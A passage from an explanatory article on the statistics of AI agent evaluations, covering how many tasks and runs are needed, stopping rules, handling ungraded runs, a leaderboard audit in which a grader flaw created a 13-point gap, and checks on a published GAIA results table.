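| Miller's D of 1/9, no run noise | 969 |
| Corrected D of 1/12, no run noise | 727 |
| Corrected D, ten runs per question | 1,018 |
| Corrected D, one run per question | 3,634 |

Miller concludes that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions. For pass-or-fail tasks like these, 1,000 is about right with ten runs per question but far too few with one.

The invented agents need fewer tasks because they rarely fail and tend to fail on the same tasks. With ten runs each, the differences between their scores on each task have a variance of 0.00728, so detecting a 2-point difference would take about 143 tasks. With forty tasks, the smallest difference detectable with 80% power is 3.8 points. A claim about new templates would require about 290 tasks, twice as many, drawn from 73 templates.

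The company with the 11% limit needs a different calculation because it cares about one agent's failure rate. To get a 95% interval for new tasks of plus or minus 3 points, the evaluators would need about 170 tasks with ten runs each or 320 tasks with one. Even then, if the agent's true rate were 8%, the interval's upper end would fall below 11% only about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to land above 8% as below it. For an 80% chance of an upper end below 11%, they would need about 345 tasks with ten runs each or 650 with one.

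### Nine runs or a thousand tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues give advice that looks much cheaper. They recommend 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, and 36 to detect a 1-point gain, also with 80% power. A "run" here is a pass through all 500 tasks, so 36 runs means 18,000 attempts per agent. Their formula is:

runs per agent = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the benchmark score from one pass to the next. The calculation uses 1.5 points, a typical value in the experiments. Detecting a 1-point gain would take 8 runs with the lowest observed σ and 51 with the highest.

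Because σ measures only variation between passes, the formula treats the 500 tasks as fixed. It shows whether a gain would hold up if someone reran the same benchmark, while Miller's formula shows whether it would hold up on new tasks. Suppose the gap between two agents' true success rates varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 14 points, so that D is 0.02. The smallest gains they could detect would then be:

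| Passes through the 500 tasks, per agent | On the same tasks | On new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.0 points | 2.7 points |
| 36 | 1.0 point | 2.0 points |
| Unlimited | Any difference | 1.8 points |

Detecting a 1-point gain on new tasks would take at least 1,570 tasks, however many runs each one had.

### Pilots and stopping rules

Evaluators can estimate the variance components in all these formulas from an earlier evaluation or a small pilot. The pilot needs repeated runs, and Miller advises drawing whole clusters so that it also captures the correlation within them.

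A pilot is a better guide to the number of runs than to the number of tasks. If the invented data were a pilot that happened to include a task the agent always passes instead of task 40, B would have been 0.0135. At 20 runs per task written, the best number of runs would have changed only from 5 to 8, but the evaluators would have planned about 75 tasks instead of 170 for an interval of plus or minus 3 points. Planning for a larger B than the pilot estimate is safer, especially when failures are rare.

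Evaluators should also decide in advance when to stop. If they test for a difference after collecting each fifth of the data and stop as soon as the p-value is below 0.05, two equally good agents have about a 14% chance of appearing to differ, instead of 5%. The simplest remedy is to fix the numbers of tasks and runs and analyse the results once. Evaluators who want to test five times can require a p-value below 0.01 each time, or use a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals that are wider than ordinary confidence intervals but stay valid whenever sampling stops.

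The same applies to other choices that could favour one result, such as how to group tasks into families or which crashes to retry. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026), which replays finished benchmarks to see how few tasks would have led to the same decision, recommends making these choices beforehand and reporting them. It cautions that its results describe completed records and don't predict performance on future tasks.

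### When no more tasks exist

When nobody can write new tasks for a benchmark, adding variants of the existing ones helps little if the claim concerns new templates. Forty more tasks from the same ten templates would lower the standard error from 5.2 points to 5.0, while forty from ten new templates would lower it to 3.7.

More runs still improve the estimate for the existing tasks, and evaluators can concentrate them where outcomes vary. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes a two-stage design in which every task gets a few pilot runs and the remaining runs go mainly to the tasks whose pilot results varied most. The evaluators fix the pilot's size and its weight in the final average beforehand, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

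In theory, the best allocation gives each task runs in proportion to the standard deviation of its outcomes. For the invented data, this would cut the standard error for a rerun from 1.0 point to about 0.5 with the same 400 runs. That is the largest reduction the method could achieve, because it assumes we already know which tasks vary. The standard error for new tasks would fall only from 3.1 points to 3.0.

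To estimate an agent's score on the existing tasks, at least some of them need a second run. A single run per task gives an unbiased score but can't show how much that score would change in a rerun. This problem doesn't arise when estimating performance on new tasks. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) propose running every task once and repeating a random subset, choosing all runs before seeing any outcomes. On 880 coding problems with 220 repeats, their intervals were narrower than those from 1,100 randomly chosen runs for 15 of 16 model configurations, typically by 31%. On agent records, however, they were narrower in only 6 of 144 conditions, so agent evaluators can't count on getting narrower intervals.

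Another option is to vary something other than the task. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared ways to allocate a fixed number of model calls on a question benchmark. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that asked new questions until none were left. The plan then repeated the questions with different prompt wordings, and its error eventually fell to half that of asking every question once in a single wording.

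On a safety benchmark where language models judge the answers, Messing projected that using three judges and three prompt wordings would halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repeats with the same three judges would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Averaging over wordings or judges makes sense only if the claim is meant to apply across them.

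### Failed and missing runs

A run that ends without a grade is different from one in which the agent failed. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents with 1,080 runs, an agent that uses up its budget has failed. If a technical fault stops a run, the evaluators repeat it. If they still can't score it, they report two results, one counting the run as a failure and one as a success. They were eventually able to score every run, so the two results were the same.

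Suppose 20 of the 400 hypothetical runs had no grade and the other 380 included all 32 failures. The failure rate would be between 8% and 13%, before allowing for sampling error, and the company's 11% limit falls within that range. Evaluators who stored ungraded runs as 0 would report 8% without noticing the problem. In a capability test, where 0 means the agent did not succeed, storing ungraded runs as 0 makes the agent look worse.

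If few runs are ungraded, stating the number may be enough. *NFTBench* (2026), which tests agents on transactions in digital tokens, counts 11 of its 3,195 runs as failures because they have no grade report. It also lists them by model, which matters because eight of the 11 belong to Opus 5.5.

### A 13-point gap that came from the grader

Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, shows how large the effect can be. The November 2026 audit used published records from two leaderboards, including the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). HAL had tested nine models on airline customer-service tasks with two kinds of agent software, Tool-Calling, which was written for the benchmark, and the Generalist, which was not. On the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling, and it scored lower with eight of the nine models.

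The benchmark's grader runs only when a conversation formally ends. The Generalist often sent a last message to the simulated customer and exited without formally ending the conversation, and HAL stored the ungraded run as a failure. The grader had graded 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of the Generalist's. When Liu applied the benchmark's own rule to the ungraded runs, the Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, and the two agents tied.

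Most of the gain came from tasks that only require looking something up. The rule passes these whenever the database is unchanged, even if the agent did nothing useful. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist rose from 28% to 33%, and all 23 of the newly passed runs contained the required change. So we can conclude from the tie that the two were graded unequally, but not that they are equally good at customer service. The results for single models are also too imprecise to rank the software. The order reversed for one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its Generalist score comes from 41 runs, so the 10-point difference has an unpaired interval of about ±19 points.

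No error bar would have revealed the problem. The Generalist's 30% came from 531 runs, so its standard error for a rerun of the same tasks was at most 2 points, but regrading raised the figure by 13 points. Repeating the evaluation would have reproduced the mistake, and more runs would have made the wrong figure look more precise. A note that only 51% of the runs had a grade would have warned readers.

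HAL's maintainers confirmed the problem within five weeks of Liu's report and now describe the Generalist's scores as a lower bound, but they have not changed the archived scores. Liu also found that HAL's reported cost was exactly twice the true cost in 70 of 134 runs, so evaluators who take c2 from a published table should check it before using it.

On the other leaderboard, for the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, regrading old runs with newer software lowered four scores by 59 to 82 points. The newer software failed to recognise the type of agent and rebuilt the test environment without some of its tools. Liu expects similar errors elsewhere, because other benchmarks also combine graders, logs and agent software written by different people. That is plausible, but two leaderboards are too few to tell how common the errors are.

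### What to report

A reader should be able to tell what the error bar covers and recalculate it. For the invented evaluation, a full report would include:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 40, with the benchmark and grader versions |
| Families | Ten templates, four tasks each |
| Runs | Ten per task, 400 in all |
| Graded runs | 400 of 400, no retries |
| Seeds | Five per task, two runs each, not shared between tasks |
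| Target | Failure rate on new tasks from new templates |
| Estimate and standard error | 8%, 5.2 points |
| Method | Standard error clustered by template; interval from a wild cluster bootstrap |
| Level and interval | 95%, 0% to 20% |
| Task-level data | A file with one row per run |

NIST asks evaluators to state whether they are reporting "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the tested questions, or "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider set those questions represent. A report that compares agents should also give each paired difference with its interval. Task-level data are the most useful thing to report, because readers can use them to cluster the results differently or compare two agents task by task. Liu's audit was possible only because HAL had published complete records of its runs.

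*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* proposes a similar list, called an evaluation card. It covers the benchmark version, the agent's settings, the number of trials, the seeds and the scoring rules, but not the target, the task families or how the interval was calculated.

### Checking a published table

The same paper's GAIA results show what a reader can work out without those entries. The table gives the number of questions, the 64 runs per question, the accuracy, the 95% interval, the between-task variance and the ICC, but not what the interval covers. For GPT-5 on level 3, as noted earlier, the interval matches the spread of the question averages. If the other intervals are also for new questions, each should extend t × √(between-task variance/number of questions) on either side of the accuracy, where t is between 1.99 and 2.06.

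| GAIA level and model | Questions | Between-task variance | Calculated half-width | Published half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, GPT-4o | 53 | 0.100 | 8.7 points | 8.7 points |
| Level 1, GPT-5 | 53 | 0.185 | 11.9 points | 9.4 points |
| Level 2, GPT-4o | 86 | 0.119 | 7.4 points | 7.4 points |
| Level 2, GPT-5 | 86 | 0.187 | 9.3 points | 9.3 points |
| Level 3, GPT-4o | 26 | 0.019 | 5.6 points | 5.6 points |
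| Level 3, GPT-5 | 26 | 0.160 | 16.2 points | 16.2 points |

Five of the six intervals match, so the table almost certainly describes new questions and treats the questions as independent. In the second row, either the variance or the interval must be wrong, and it is probably the interval. With 62.3% correct, the total variance is 0.623 × 0.377 = 0.235, and multiplying by the ICC of 0.774 gives 0.182, close to the published variance of 0.185. The interval should therefore run from about 50.4% to 74.2% instead of 52.9% to 71.7%.

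The same check suggests a different kind of mistake in the paper's results for FRAMES, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. For the model Qwen3-235B, the published between-task variance is 0.169, but the interval and the ICC both imply about 0.14, so the variance is probably the wrong figure.

On level 3, GPT-5 scored 37.6 points higher than GPT-4o, with an unpaired interval of about 21 to 54 points for the difference. A paired interval might well be narrower, but it can't be calculated from the table because the paper gives neither the score for each question nor the correlation between the two models' scores.
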